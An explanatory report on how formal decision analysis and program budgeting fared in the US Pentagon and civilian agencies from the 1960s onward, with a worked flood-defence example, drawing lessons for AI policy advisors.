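# What the Failures of Formal Decision Analysis in Government Predict for AI Policy Advisors

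## What formal decision analysis and AI policy advisors are

Formal decision analysis covers methods that set out the options, consequences and values behind a choice explicitly, usually in numbers. From the 1960s on, governments tried to make these methods central to their decisions, first about weapons and later about social programs, city services, diplomacy and nuclear waste. A few of these efforts lasted, but in most cases governments dropped the effort, ignored the results, or used them to defend choices they had already made. Governments are now turning to AI systems for much of the same work, and this report calls such systems AI policy advisors. The record of formal decision analysis is long enough to suggest how they will fare.

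### The steps

The methods go by several names but share six steps. The analyst states what the decision maker wants to achieve, lists ways to achieve it, estimates the consequences of each, puts a value on those consequences, compares the options, and revises any earlier step that now looks wrong.

The RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation, did much of the early work on formal decision analysis for the US Air Force. Its textbook *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968) lists five elements that every such analysis contains: objectives, alternatives, costs, a model and a criterion. The model is a simplified picture of the situation that estimates what each option would cost and how far it would meet the objective. It can be a computer program, a war game on a sand table or a page of prose. The criterion is the rule that ranks the options. The sequence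 has hardly changed in almost sixty years. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which UK departments must follow when they propose significant public spending, tells officials to set objectives, draw up a long list of options, analyse a short list in detail and identify a preferred option.

Quade and Boucher thought revision was the key to the whole process, though it is the easiest step to leave out. "Too often the objectives are multiple, conflicting, and obscure," they wrote, and one pass at a problem is seldom enough. The analyst repeats the process until the answer is satisfactory or the time or money runs out.

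### A flood defence, worked through

Suppose a ministry has to protect a river town. A high wall costs £100 million and will hold whatever the river does. A low bank costs £40 million and will hold if river levels rise mildly over the coming decades, but if they rise heavily the water will top it and do £150 million of damage. The ministry's hydrologist puts the chance of a heavy rise at 0.3. A decision tree lays this out with one set of branches for the choice and another for what the river does:

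```
Build the high wall (£100m)
├── heavy rise, 0.3: no damage        total £100m
└── mild rise,  0.7: no damage        total £100m

Build the low bank (£40m)
├── heavy rise, 0.3: £150m damage     total £190m
└── mild rise,  0.7: no damage        total  £40m
```

To get an option's expected value, the analyst multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results. For the low bank that is 0.3 × 190 + 0.7 × 40, or £85 million, against £100 million for the wall. The bank wins. (No actual future costs £85 million. The bill will be either 40 or 190, and the expected value is what it would average over many such towns.)

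If the chance of a heavy rise is 0.5 rather than 0.3, the bank's expected cost goes up to £115 million and the wall becomes the better choice. The choice changes at 0.4, which analysts call the switching value. This is often more useful to a minister than the expected values, since someone who doesn't know whether 0.3 is right may still have a view on whether the true figure is above 0.4. Costs have switching values too. In an invented project in HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), an initial investment of £2 million could grow to about £2.58 million, an overrun of 29%, before the project stopped being worthwhile.

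A value judgment can also reverse the answer. Suppose the households behind the bank earn half what the average taxpayer earns. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2022), the previous edition, explained how to weight gains and losses by income. On the simplest assumption, an extra pound is worth twice as much to someone on £20,000 a year as to someone on £40,000, so the ministry might count each pound of these households' losses double. The bank's expected cost becomes 40 + 0.3 × 300, or £130 million, and the wall is again the better choice. Any weight above about 1.33 has the same effect. The estimates about the river haven't changed, and the hydrologist is no better qualified than anyone else to choose the weight.

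The next step is revision. An engineer who has seen these results proposes a third option, a low bank on wide foundations. It costs £55 million now, and another £60 million if river gauges show a heavy rise coming and the ministry has to raise the bank. Its expected cost is 55 + 0.3 × 60, or £73 million.

| Expected cost, £ million | Chance of heavy rise 0.3 | Chance 0.5 | Chance 0.3, damage counted double |
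|---|---|---|---|
| High wall | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Low bank | 85 | 115 | 130 |
| Low bank on wide foundations | 73 | 85 | 73 |

The new option is best in every column. With damage counted at face value, the plain bank beats it only if the chance of a heavy rise is below one in six, and the high wall beats it only if that chance is above three in four. The choice therefore no longer depends on whether the chance is 0.3 or 0.5. It now depends on whether the gauges will give warning in time and whether a future government will pay for the raising.

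The UK government's *Accounting for the effects of climate change*, official guidance for analysts, works through a similar pair of walls and gets the sum wrong. Its upgradeable wall costs 60 now. If climate impacts turn out high, which has a probability of one half, the upgrade costs another 50 and the wall brings a benefit of 170. The guidance puts the net gain in that case at 70 and the expected value at +5, and recommends the wall. But 170 − 60 − 50 is 60, so the expected value is zero. The upgradeable wall still beats the standard one, which has an expected value of −15, but it only breaks even against building nothing. Anyone can find this mistake by redoing the arithmetic, whereas a mistake in a minister's hunch is much harder to find, and that is a fair part of the case for writing the numbers down.

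Sometimes analysts decline to give a probability at all. In another example from the same guidance, a new school or hospital that relies on its town's existing flood defences is worth a net £300 million if the world warms by 2°C and £100 million if it warms by 4°C. With its own defences, it is worth £250 million either way. The guidance leaves the choice to the decision maker's appetite for risk. But an official who cares only about the average result and chooses to rely on the existing defences is still implicitly assuming that the chance of the hotter case is below one in four.

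### How the methods differ

*The Essentials of a Planning-Programming-Budgeting System* (DonVito, 1969), another RAND paper, treated systems analysis, cost-benefit analysis and cost-effectiveness analysis as basically one approach, and practitioners do use the labels loosely. The methods still differ in what their users must do.

Systems analysis compares alternative ways to reach an objective by their cost and effectiveness. RAND developed it for defence from the operations research of the Second World War, which had dealt with questions such as how best to place destroyers around a convoy. In those problems everyone agreed on what success meant. Systems analysts moved on to weapons that were years from use, and then to strategy, where much of the work was deciding what the objective should be. Quade and Boucher illustrated the difference with a man buying a washing machine, who need only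 compare price and capacity. If he instead wants to raise his family's standard of living, and the options include a car, a piano and a trip to Europe, he and his wife first have to work out what they want.

Cost-benefit analysis adds up a policy's gains and losses in money to see whether the gains are larger, so it can show whether the policy is worth doing at all. The flood example is a small case. A real analysis would also discount future effects, giving them less weight the further off they are. HM Treasury discounts by 3.5% a year for the first thirty years, so £1,000 of benefit in year five counts as £842 today. Where analysts cannot value the main benefits in money, as with national security, they use cost-effectiveness analysis, which puts only the costs into money. HM Treasury also warns officials against rejecting a proposal just because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below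 some threshold, since the ratio leaves out anything analysts could not value in money.

Decision analysis, in the narrow sense, means choosing between options using the probabilities of their outcomes and the decision maker's own stated values for those outcomes. According to the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, Ronald Howard coined the name in 1966, and Howard Raiffa of Harvard defined the aim as a choice "consistent with personal basic judgments and preferences". The values need not be monetary. Brown (2012), in *Decision theory as an aid to private choice*, described using the method at 55 to decide whether to replace an arthritic hip at once or wait ten years. He put the chance of needing a second operation at 40% and scored that outcome 50, against 90 if one operation was enough. Immediate surgery therefore had an expected score of 74, against 60 for waiting, so he had the operation.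 He had been confident that he would avoid jolts, but two months later he took a high-impact aerobics class against his surgeon's advice and dislodged the new hip. Multiattribute utility analysis extends the method to several objectives by scoring each option on each objective and combining the scores with weights.

Many practitioners play down the final number. Buede (1979), in *Decision Analysis*, wrote that most of them were finding that the real improvement came from the understanding a decision maker gains by taking part. If that is right, an official who receives only the finished answer misses most of the benefit.

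The planning-programming-budgeting system, or PPBS, is a management system with analysis as one of its parts. It groups spending by objective, looks several years ahead and ties analysis to the budget. An ordinary budget lists spending on salaries, buildings and equipment, whereas in DonVito's example of PPBS, the teachers, classrooms and playground equipment of an early childhood program all appear under that program. The flood ministry would have to show in one place everything it spends on keeping towns dry, for years ahead, and finish its study of the wall in time for the next budget. This takes new accounts, new data and a new timetable, while a single study takes a few analysts and some months. DonVito thought an organisation could adopt the analysis alone to good effect, though it would lose part of the benefit.

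Somebody still has to choose when using any of these methods. Quade and Boucher quoted Alain Enthoven, who ran systems analysis at the Pentagon, as saying that analysis of national policy cannot be independent of values, and that the analyst's job is to show the policy maker exactly where the value judgments come in.

### AI policy advisors

An AI policy advisor is an AI system that helps officials or politicians choose a policy by forecasting, comparing options, summarising evidence or drafting advice. In the flood case, it might estimate the 0.3, suggest the wide foundations, summarise the research on flood damage or write the memo to the minister. It might also do all of these in reply to a one-line question. An answer to "should we build the wall?" depends on some weight for poor households' losses, even if nobody has written that weight down. Enthoven's demand of analysts is therefore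 harder to enforce when the advice is a fluent paragraph than when it is a table.

Software that decides individual cases differs from an AI policy advisor. A program that approves or refuses a benefit claim, or a grant for flood repairs, applies an existing policy to one person. That person can appeal, and auditors can check thousands of the program's decisions against the rules. Policy advice is about what the rules should be. The ministry chooses its flood defence once, finds out decades later how well it works, and never sees what the other option would have done. Bad policy advice can go unnoticed for a long time, so evidence about claims software applies only partly to policy advisors.

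### Uptake and use

Uptake means regular use of a method or tool in an organisation, whether or not it changes any decisions. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Talwalkar and two colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. They distinguish between an organisation buying an AI tool, which its staff may never open, staff consulting it regularly and by choice, and staff relying on it. The study measures reliance by how often staff replace their first judgment with the tool's. One interviewee from public health and welfare called AI recommendations "just another piece of information for decision-makers to consider", which describes regular consultation with perhaps very little reliance.

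Officials can also use the advice in different ways. If the minister meant to build the plain bank but orders the wide foundations after reading the analysis, the use is instrumental, because the analysis changed a specific decision. If the ministry builds what it always meant to build, but its engineers start to think of defences as things they can enlarge later, the use is conceptual, because the analysis changed how they see the problem without settling any decision. Use is symbolic when the analysis serves to justify a decision already made or to make the ministry look rational. An example is a minister who has promised the town a high wall and asks the analysts whether the chance of a heavy rise could be closer to 0.5. All three uses look much alike on paper, with the same model and the same table in the file, so counts of how many officials use a tool provide little evidence of how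 they use it.

Officials may ignore good advice, or they may follow advice that is wrong or biased. If the chance of a heavy rise really is 0.3 and the minister builds the high wall anyway, the public pays £100 million, when the best option had an expected cost of £73 million. If the chance is really 0.8 and an AI advisor reports 0.1, a minister who trusts it builds the plain bank, at an expected cost of £160 million against £100 million for the wall. The 0.1 could be an honest error, or it could come from someone who wanted a low-cost project. Getting officials to follow advice more often helps with the first problem but makes the second worse. Most of the older record concerns analysis that officials set aside, so its relevance to AI advisors depends largely on why they did so, and on whether those reasons still apply to a system that answers in seconds and in plain prose.

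## Systems analysis and program budgeting in the Pentagon, from 1961

By the late 1950s, analysts at RAND had seen officials set their work aside. Enthoven (1968), in *Oral History Transcript*, remembered his frustration as a young economist there. He thought the studies were good and the problems important, but the results "seemed to be ending up in the files". Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics department, suggested that he take a year's leave to see the Pentagon at first hand, and Enthoven went in 1960. After John F. Kennedy won the presidency, he made Robert McNamara, the president of Ford, his Secretary of Defense. McNamara chose Hitch as comptroller, and Hitch telephoned Enthoven almost at once.

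They joined a department in which each military service drew up and defended its own budget, and the Secretary had only a limited part in reviewing it (McCaffery and Jones, *Reform of Program Budgeting in the Department of Defense*, 2005). The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended forces, but nobody told the Secretary what they would cost, and budget officials recommended totals without saying what forces the money would buy. In 1961 the Navy showed McNamara a careful calculation, based on the list of targets, of how many missile submarines the country needed. The Navy did not mention the Air Force, which then held most of the strategic nuclear weapons.

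Wilfred McNeil, comptroller from 1949 to 1959, thought the newcomers didn't know what the usual practice had been. In testimony to Congress reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *First DoD Comptroller slams naive reformers who invented PPBS* (2022), he pointed to the B-52 bomber, a program of 500 or more aircraft spread over several years, and said nobody had started it without some knowledge of what it would cost in later years. He was probably right that the old Pentagon planned ahead, but it had no regular way to compare a bomber with a submarine.

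Kennedy distrusted the military services' planning and told McNamara to put civilians in charge of it. McCaffery and Jones conclude that the new budgeting system had as much to do with control and politics as with rational planning.

### The yearly cycle

To set up PPBS, Hitch's staff kept the ordinary defence budget and sorted the same dollars a second time by mission, into categories such as strategic retaliatory forces, continental air and missile defence, and tactical air forces. A bomber, its fuel and its crew's pay now appeared together, alongside the Navy's missile submarines, which did much the same job.

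The multiyear plan listed the forces the Secretary had approved and what they would cost. Enthoven insisted that it was a record of what past decisions implied, not a blueprint. It was meant to give anyone who proposed a change a fixed baseline to compare it with.

In the mid-1960s, the annual planning and budgeting cycle went roughly as follows. In the spring the Joint Chiefs submitted the forces they wanted. Over the summer Enthoven's analysts wrote a Draft Presidential Memorandum for each large mission, comparing the cost and effectiveness of several sizes and mixes of force and arguing for one. The services and the Chiefs replied with their objections, and McNamara decided. His staff then entered the decisions in the multiyear plan, and in the autumn the services priced its first year to produce the budget that went to Congress in January.

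The memoranda gave the Secretary several options because he could only accept or reject a single agreed proposal. In 1968 the Joint Chiefs agreed on a set of forces that would have cost $110 billion. The year before, the department had asked Congress for close to $80 billion, and Congress had cut even that significantly. Enthoven's staff would price the Chiefs' forces, work out what forces the comptroller's budget could buy, and describe options in between.

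The Systems Analysis office began in 1961 as part of the comptroller's staff and became a separate office in 1965, headed by Enthoven as an assistant secretary. He never liked the name, because most of the work was not technical. His staff checked the services' requests. Each year the Air Force asked for more tactical aircraft, the Navy for more carriers, the Marines for more aircraft of their own, and the Army for armed helicopters that could do much of the same work. Enthoven thought it healthy for each service to press its case, provided the Secretary also heard the case against it from someone independent of the services.

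McNamara insisted on seeing every study done in the department, though the services were used to reporting only their conclusions. Enthoven had advised against this because he feared that the services would press their analysts to distort the results once the Secretary could read everything. McNamara replied that it was Enthoven's job to keep the studies honest.

### A missile defence for American cities

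The Army wanted to build an anti-ballistic missile system to protect American cities from a Soviet attack. Pentagon analysts had studied the subject for some time. The director of research had Kent, then a brigadier general, compare the full range of programs for limiting damage from a nuclear attack, as Kent describes in *Thinking About America's Defense*. But the offices involved still disagreed on dozens of points about how well the Army's system would work.

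McNamara told Enthoven and the Secretary of the Army to go through all the calculations together and agree on the arithmetic. Where their judgments still differed, they had to write down the evidence on each side and work out how much each disagreement affected the result.

Most of the disagreements turned out to make very little difference. One long argument was about "preferential defense", in which the Army would place interceptors between cities and decide at the last minute which cities to give up in order to save the others. In theory this saved more lives, but it had serious practical problems. The two men ran the calculation with and without it, found that the answer barely changed, and dropped the subject.

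The assumption that did matter had received very little attention. The Army had taken its figures for future Soviet missiles from the official intelligence estimates, which looked like the responsible thing to do. Those estimates assumed that the United States would have no missile defence. If the Soviet Union responded to one by adding multiple warheads and decoys, most of the benefit would disappear. The estimates that McNamara gave Congress in 1967 and 1968 were roughly these:

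| Case | American deaths in an all-out exchange |
|---|---|
| No defence of cities | about 120 million |
| Large defence, no Soviet reaction | about 40 million |
| Large defence, full Soviet reaction | more than 100 million |

The defence would therefore save about 80 million lives or fewer than 20 million, depending on how the Soviet Union responded. Enthoven did not believe anyone could calculate or meaningfully estimate the probability of a Soviet reaction, so his table included no figure like the hydrologist's 0.3 in the flood example. When he was unsure of a quantity, he often ran the calculation with a low value, a high value and the most probable one, and showed all three results. If they differed a lot, the Secretary knew where he needed to use his own judgment and where it might be worth paying for insurance. In this case it was fairly easy to judge that the Soviets would probably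 react, because an effective American defence would have taken away their power to retaliate and the countermeasures were not very expensive. Enthoven credited McNamara with spotting this from calculations the office had done for him.

In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, McNamara argued that a $40 billion antimissile system against the Soviet Union would be futile, then announced a light system, costing about $5 billion, against a possible Chinese attack. President Johnson was under pressure from Congress and the Joint Chiefs to build something, and many historians regard the light system as a political concession. The analysis helped hold off the large system but had much less to do with the decision to build the small one.

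### The conditions that favoured it

In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky listed the conditions behind the method's progress in the Defense Department. Few other departments could meet those conditions when Johnson extended PPBS to the civilian agencies in 1965.

Hitch and Enthoven brought years of RAND work on defence problems and a vocabulary they shared with their colleagues, so they did not have to invent their subject while running a department. Their Secretary asked for analysis, and the missile defence review depended on the Secretary at nearly every step. The services already employed planners, who disliked the new system but could learn it. Within a few years, according to McCaffery and Jones, the services were learning how to compete under the new rules.

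Other conditions were specific to defence. Budgets were rising, so a program that compared poorly with others might only grow more slowly. The department could also tolerate large errors, because a poor choice of aircraft wastes billions but doesn't deprive households of a service they use every week, and the aircraft may never be tested in war. A few people at the top could make the important decisions. If the Secretary orders a thousand missiles and Congress pays, the country gets them, whereas a plan to improve children's reading still depends on thousands of teachers.

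The list is plausible, but Wildavsky drew it up afterwards to explain one favourable case, so we can't tell from it which conditions were necessary. The years after 1969 offer a partial test, because the Pentagon then had a Secretary who wanted less central analysis, and its budget fell for several years in real terms. The yearly process continued, but the central analysts lost influence. This suggests that the process depended on fewer of Wildavsky's conditions than the analysts' influence did.

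### What the method can take credit for

Enthoven testified that the main changes in American forces in those years would have happened with or without PPBS. Kennedy and McNamara came into office wanting better-protected nuclear missiles and stronger conventional forces, and they would probably have bought them under any budget system. The testimony deserves weight because Enthoven had good reason to claim more credit for PPBS, though he also had a motive to claim less, since critics were blaming his office for several unpopular decisions.

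Enthoven thought the problems his office handled had no best answer, and that the aim was to "avoid disaster and gross waste". Analysis helped to stop some options that don't appear in a list of the forces McNamara bought, and the clearest example is the large missile defence. A smaller example came from outside defence, when McNamara led a cabinet committee on oil imports and had his own economists work for it. Coal producers and railroads wanted tighter limits on imported heavy fuel oil, to protect jobs in Appalachia. The economists found that each extra job would cost electricity users in the Northeast at least $12,000 a year, and probably many times that. They also expected nuclear power to make the question irrelevant within a few years. The government did nothing about the proposal, and it was forgotten. Enthoven thought the nuclear forecast was probably the reason, so the cost estimate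 may not have decided the outcome.

The case for conceptual use is better. By 1968 the services, the Joint Chiefs and the Secretary's staff worked from the same pool of information. Enthoven doubted that the Navy could again present a submarine plan that left out the Air Force. He hoped the lasting contribution would be a debate more about "what's right than who's right".

Many officers disagreed. The OSD Historical Office's official history of Pentagon acquisition has a section on 1965 to 1968 titled "'Systems Analysis' Becomes a Fighting Term". Gordon, McNicol and Jack, in a later history quoted by Jones and McCaffery (2005) in *Reform of the Planning, Programming, Budgeting System, and Management Control*, say the real question in these fights was less "How much is enough?" than "Who is in charge?" Enthoven partly agreed, calling clear analysis the Secretary's "only effective line of defense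 in the political arena". McNamara could have overruled the generals without it, but he would have had little except his own judgment to set against their professional judgment. Giving the Secretary a way to defend his decisions may have been the method's largest effect in the 1960s, and it would have been just as useful to a Secretary whose decisions were wrong.

### The TFX and Vietnam

The TFX, a fighter-bomber later named the F-111, was then the largest military procurement in American history. McNamara had the Air Force and the Navy share one basic aircraft, and the Defense Department promised this would save a billion dollars. By 1967 the savings had not appeared, and the estimated cost of the Navy's version had reached $10 million a plane, including support. A Senate subcommittee spent seven years on the contract, and its hearings filled thirteen volumes. The New York Review of Books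 called the TFX "one of the biggest blunders" of the Kennedy-Johnson-McNamara years.

At a 1967 hearing, Senator Henry Jackson asked Enthoven why systems analysis, which the Pentagon had used to cancel the Skybolt missile, had not shown whether a shared aircraft was a sound idea. Enthoven answered that the department had settled on one aircraft by September 1961, based on a "common sense judgment" that the two services' needs were similar enough. The F-4, which both services flew, showed that a shared aircraft could work.

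Acquisition Talk's *DoD programs are over-analyzed, yet decisions remain superficial and shallow* (2022) reprints the exchange and calls the answer shocking, because writers on the period usually treat the TFX as an early showpiece of systems analysis. The F-4 was also a poor precedent because it began as a Navy jet that the Air Force later adapted, and taking weight off a carrier aircraft is easier than strengthening a land-based one for carrier use. Enthoven also told the senators that the Navy had just compared the F-111 with every alternative and found it the best choice for defending the fleet. The next year, the Navy withdrew from the program and started work on the F-14.

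The dates lend some support to Enthoven's answer, since McNamara had been in office for about eight months in September 1961 and PPBS was not fully operating until June 1964. But if Enthoven was right, the department made the largest purchase in its history without the method it was recommending to everyone else. The dates also do not excuse his mistaken assurance in 1967, when his office was at full strength. Together with his testimony about the force changes, his answer would mean that PPBS had little responsibility for either the main successes of the period or its best-known failure.

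Some opponents made the broader charge that the method did not work, and The Spectator (1969) reported that they cited Vietnam first. The American command there measured progress largely by numbers, above all the count of enemy dead, and officers whose careers depended on that count had a strong incentive to inflate it.

Defenders reply that none of this was systems analysis. Enthoven said that he planned forces several years ahead and had never been close to running operations, though for a time he flew to Hawaii about once a month to check whether the Pacific command would run short of bombs. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), he and his former assistant K. Wayne Smith wrote that their office had no prominent part in the war. The Pentagon Papers, the department's leaked history of the war, include 1967 memoranda in which Enthoven's office argued against sending more troops because the enemy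 largely controlled its own losses. Bacevich, in *Field Marshal McNamara*, also distinguishes managing the Pentagon from managing wars, and thinks McNamara learned the difference through painful experience.

This defence works better for the office than for McNamara, who was responsible for both. A body count compares no options and includes no costs, so it is hardly an analysis by the standard of RAND's own textbook. But as in the Pentagon's studies, the people who supplied the numbers had a stake in them, a problem Enthoven had worried about in 1961. Enthoven had a staff in Washington to check the services' work, while the command in Vietnam had much less independent checking of its counts.

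### Sixty years of the same process

From 1969, Richard Nixon's first Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, gave much of McNamara's power back to the services. He said he had no business deciding how many 20mm guns should go on a destroyer. Each service now planned within a spending ceiling, and the Systems Analysis office lost influence. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. In 2003 Donald Rumsfeld moved some control back to the centre, merged the program and budget reviews, and added "execution" to the name of the process, now called PPBE.

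Nixon had ended PPBS in the rest of the government. McCaffery and Jones attribute its survival in Defense partly to what the department buys, since ships and aircraft last for decades and need a long-range plan in any case. The sequence of reforms suggests that PPBS also survived because Secretaries could use the same cycle whether they wanted to centralize control or delegate it, changing only who decided at each step. The department's sixty years of using PPBS are therefore weak evidence that analysis changed its decisions.

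Critics say the process came to work in nearly the opposite way from how it was designed. Jones and McCaffery argue that large swings in defence spending left budget staff making many program decisions, so the budget determined the programs. General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, complained in the early 1980s that loyalty to the individual services still dominated. By his figures, weapons met their performance goals 70% of the time, their schedules 15% and their cost goals 10%. Acquisition Talk describes years of studies and consensus-building that rest on shallow thinking, and quotes a writer who complained of "over-study" as early as 1967.

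Congress had its own objections to the new system, which presented it with choices between weapons. Previously, the department had shown a united front and asked for a sum of money. Acquisition Talk's *If Congress doesn’t make multi-billion dollar weapon decisions, who should?* (2021) quotes Senator Karl Mundt, who said in 1967 that such decisions were in "the wrong arena" because members were not experts in defence. The appropriations committees kept using the traditional budget categories.

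In 2021 Congress created a commission to review the whole process. Its 14 members and their staff took two years and interviewed more than 400 people. The Commission on PPBE Reform's *Final Report* (2024) credits the process with bringing analysis into budget decisions and making leaders consider costs over several years, but concludes that the process is too slow for competition with China and for fast-moving commercial technology, including artificial intelligence. Several of the problems it found resemble those of 1961. Guidance documents are often late and driven by consensus. The central analytic offices lack capacity, tools and time. Budgets are hard to connect to strategy, partly because the department presents them by appropriation title and service instead of by capability, which is the problem Hitch built the program structure to solve.

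The commission proposed replacing PPBE with a Defense Resourcing System with three processes, for strategy, resource allocation and execution. The commission took several of its guiding principles from Enthoven and Smith, including choice among "explicit, balanced, and feasible alternatives". The commissioners apparently thought the original idea was sound and the department had drifted from it. They made 28 recommendations, and their chair, Robert Hale, told reporters that full adoption could take up to five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

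So far the Department of Defense has repaired the old process rather than replaced it. Its *DoD PPBE Reform Implementation Plan*, issued in January 2025, is meant to ensure that the PPBE process "meets today's demands". The plan's first objective contains 11 initiatives, including better analysis behind the planning guidance and fewer separate budget lines (ExecutiveGov, 2025). Congress ordered the department to set up a team to oversee the commission's recommendations. With its 2026 budget request, the department sought more flexibility in how it uses its money. It now calls itself the Department of War, and its reform page still refers to the PPBE process.

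The more ambitious overhaul under Secretary Pete Hegseth concerns how the Pentagon buys weapons. Everstine, in *Pentagon Acquisition Reform Moves Ahead As Budgets Grow*, reports that the overhaul will take time and that the department expects sustained budgets above $1 trillion. Wildavsky listed both rising budgets and experienced analysts as favourable conditions, but the commission found that the Pentagon did not have enough analytic capacity.

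## Program budgeting in the civilian agencies, 1965 to 1971

In August 1965, when PPBS had been fully operating in the Pentagon for little more than a year, President Johnson told his cabinet and agency heads at a breakfast that the rest of the government would adopt it. In *Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads* (Johnson 1965), he said the system would identify national goals precisely, choose the most urgent, find the cheapest effective way to reach them, show what programs would cost in later years, and measure whether each dollar bought a dollar's worth of service. He also said that "no system, no matter how refined, can make decisions for you". Each agency head was to have a central planning staff that reported to them directly.

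President Johnson wanted agencies to submit program budgets by the following spring, along with their first studies. In October 1965, the president's Budget Bureau sent instructions for the planning-programming-budgeting system (PPBS) to 22 agencies and suggested that 17 more seriously consider adopting it. According to *PPBS comes to Washington* (Held, 1966), departments first used the system in May 1966 to submit rough spending plans for a fiscal year starting fourteen months later. They'd had about seven months to prepare, while the Pentagon had taken about three years, with analysts who already knew its problems from their work at RAND.

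### What the agencies had to write

If the flood ministry had been one of the 22 agencies, it would have begun with a program structure that listed walls, river gauges and dredging under protecting towns. For each large program it would have written a program memorandum, much like the ones Enthoven's staff wrote for McNamara. A program and financial plan would have set out in tables what each program was expected to produce and cost over several years. The decision tree for the river wall would have gone into a special study.

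Congress still voted money under the old accounts, such as salaries and construction. An agency with a program budget would therefore also have needed a "crosswalk", a table showing how the program totals added up to the appropriations. In effect, it would have kept two versions of one budget, and officials short of time would have had reason to put the appropriations version first, because that version brought in the money.

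After a year, Johnson (1966) complained in *Memorandum on the Operation of the Government-Wide Planning, Programing, and Budgeting Systems* that too many agencies had been slow to set up the system, and that those that had it often didn't use it for top management decisions. He wrote that much of the analysis also needed "substantial improvement". He told agency heads that nobody would question objectives or offer alternatives unless they personally insisted, and he had the Budget Director report on their progress every quarter.

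By 1968 the Budget Bureau had begun asking for full memoranda only on major issues. This made the work more manageable, but the Bureau also gave up its aim of reviewing everything an agency did.

### What the surveys found

In 1969 the Joint Economic Committee of Congress published *The Analysis and Evaluation of Public Expenditures*, a three-volume collection of papers that contains much of the best evidence on how PPBS was going. One of the papers, *The Status of PPB in Federal Agencies*, was written by Keith Marvin of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, and Andrew Rouse of the Budget Bureau. It drew on surveys that involved more than 400 interviews and a close look at 16 domestic agencies. In 21 agencies, the equivalent of about 2,500 full-time staff worked on PPBS.

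The agencies had not simply ignored the president. But Rouse, Edwin Harper and Fred Kramer concluded in *Implementation and Use of PPB in Sixteen Federal Agencies* (1969) that, with a few exceptions, agencies were planning and budgeting much as they had before. In the terms now used for AI tools, the system had considerable uptake but little instrumental use.

Marvin and Rouse sorted the agencies into five groups and examined thirteen factors that might explain why some had made more progress than others. Five of the factors were present wherever progress was substantial, which suggests that an agency needed several advantages at once. The attitude of the agency head mattered most.

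That fits what Johnson had told the agency heads in 1966 and McNamara's role at the Pentagon. Some of the influence may have run the other way, since a head who receives useful studies has a reason to become enthusiastic about analysis. But a head who never asks for studies, or never reads them, can make even the best analysis irrelevant, so it would be surprising if heads' attitudes were only a result of the studies they received.

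David Novick, one of the RAND economists who developed program budgeting, observed in *Program Analysis Revisited* (1971) that managers do not look for analytical studies unless they are in a crisis. He considered recruiting and training analysts the largest single problem. An agency could quickly assign 120 people to PPBS but could not turn them into analysts by the following May. Novick also thought that reasonably useful analysis was scarce in the social sciences.

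### Schick on the budget routine

In *Systems for Analysis: PPB and Its Alternatives*, his paper for the congressional collection, the political scientist Allen Schick blamed budgeting itself. He argued that budget routines exist to limit conflict and meet deadlines, and that such routines drive out analysis.

A government has to produce a budget on time every year, whether or not its officials agree about what the money is for. Officials do this by starting from last year's figures and bargaining over the changes. Two officials who disagree completely about the purpose of a job-training program can still settle on a 4% increase. An analyst who asks whether the training gets anyone a job reopens the argument they have just avoided. The answer may take eighteen months, but the budget closes in a few weeks. An official who has to deliver both a study and a budget will deliver the budget and,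 if the rules require a study with it, attach a document that has the form of a study but not the analysis.

Schick treated PPBS as only one possible system for getting analysis done, and his argument favours alternatives that don't depend on the annual budget. Analysts could then choose a few questions worth the effort and finish when they had an answer, but there might be no official waiting for it. RAND had been free of the budget calendar in the 1950s, and Enthoven had seen its studies filed away. PPBS tied analysis to the budget to prevent this.

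### Wildavsky on what nobody knew

Wildavsky saw a more basic problem. He argued in *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS*, also part of the collection, that no one knew how to do program budgeting. Many people could describe it in general terms, but no one could say what it should look like in a particular agency. Ordering an agency to adopt it amounted to ordering the agency to find better policies, which no formula can do.

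He based his account of what usually happened on conversations with officials who had tried program budgeting. The Budget Bureau tells an agency to produce a program budget. The staff panic and turn to a handful of analysts from the Pentagon, who know little about the agency's field and have no time to learn. Together they send in a mass of figures, many irrelevant, that neither the agency head nor the Bureau's examiners can follow. The Bureau thanks them for the effort and explains again that they should clarify their goals, find quantitative indicators and project the costs. The staff work overtime and send in more data. The Bureau encourages them again and asks for alternatives too. The desperate staff ask the Bureau to show them how. It replies that it wouldn't want to interfere with the agency's work, and after a while everyone becomes cynical.

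Wildavsky's account is a composite that he told to make a point, so it can't show how often this happened. But it does explain how an agency could put so many people to work on PPBS and change so little. It also resembles the complaint in Johnson's memorandum about the quality of the analysis. Johnson assumed that better staff and more insistence would fix the problem, but on Wildavsky's view more insistence would only have produced more paperwork.

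Aaron Wildavsky wanted to annul what he called the "shotgun marriage" between policy analysis and budgeting. Under his proposal, agencies would stop trying to describe everything they did in program terms, and analysts would work on problems where they might learn something.

Schick and Wildavsky agreed that PPBS had tied analysis to the wrong calendar, but they differed on how much a better arrangement could achieve. If Schick was right, a government that changed its routines could get analysis of most of its programs. If Wildavsky was right, changing the routines would help with a few problems, but no arrangement could make comprehensive program budgeting work because the knowledge it needs doesn't exist.

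The Pentagon does not easily fit a simple version of Schick's argument. It also had to deliver a budget every year, yet under McNamara the deadlines did not drive out analysis. Wildavsky could explain this by the years of defence studies that came first. Schick's explanation better fits the civilian agencies, where the problem was often that a competent study had no effect on the budget.

In a 1978 paper quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Has program budgeting failed the world over?* (2020), Wildavsky also argued that program budgeting requires people to relate causes to consequences in every important area of policy, which he thought no person or group could do. Because mistakes are therefore certain, an organisation should make them easy to notice and reverse. Ordinary budget lines for personnel, supplies and maintenance are easy to change because they aren't tied to an objective. A program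 budget ties money to an objective, so the organisation pursuing it can't admit the objective was a mistake without losing its funds.

The argument about reversing mistakes is persuasive, but the argument about noticing them is weaker. A list of salaries and supplies doesn't show whether the children in a reading program can read. Wildavsky wanted errors to be visible and correctable, and the traditional budget makes them correctable mainly by leaving out objectives.

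### Health, education and welfare

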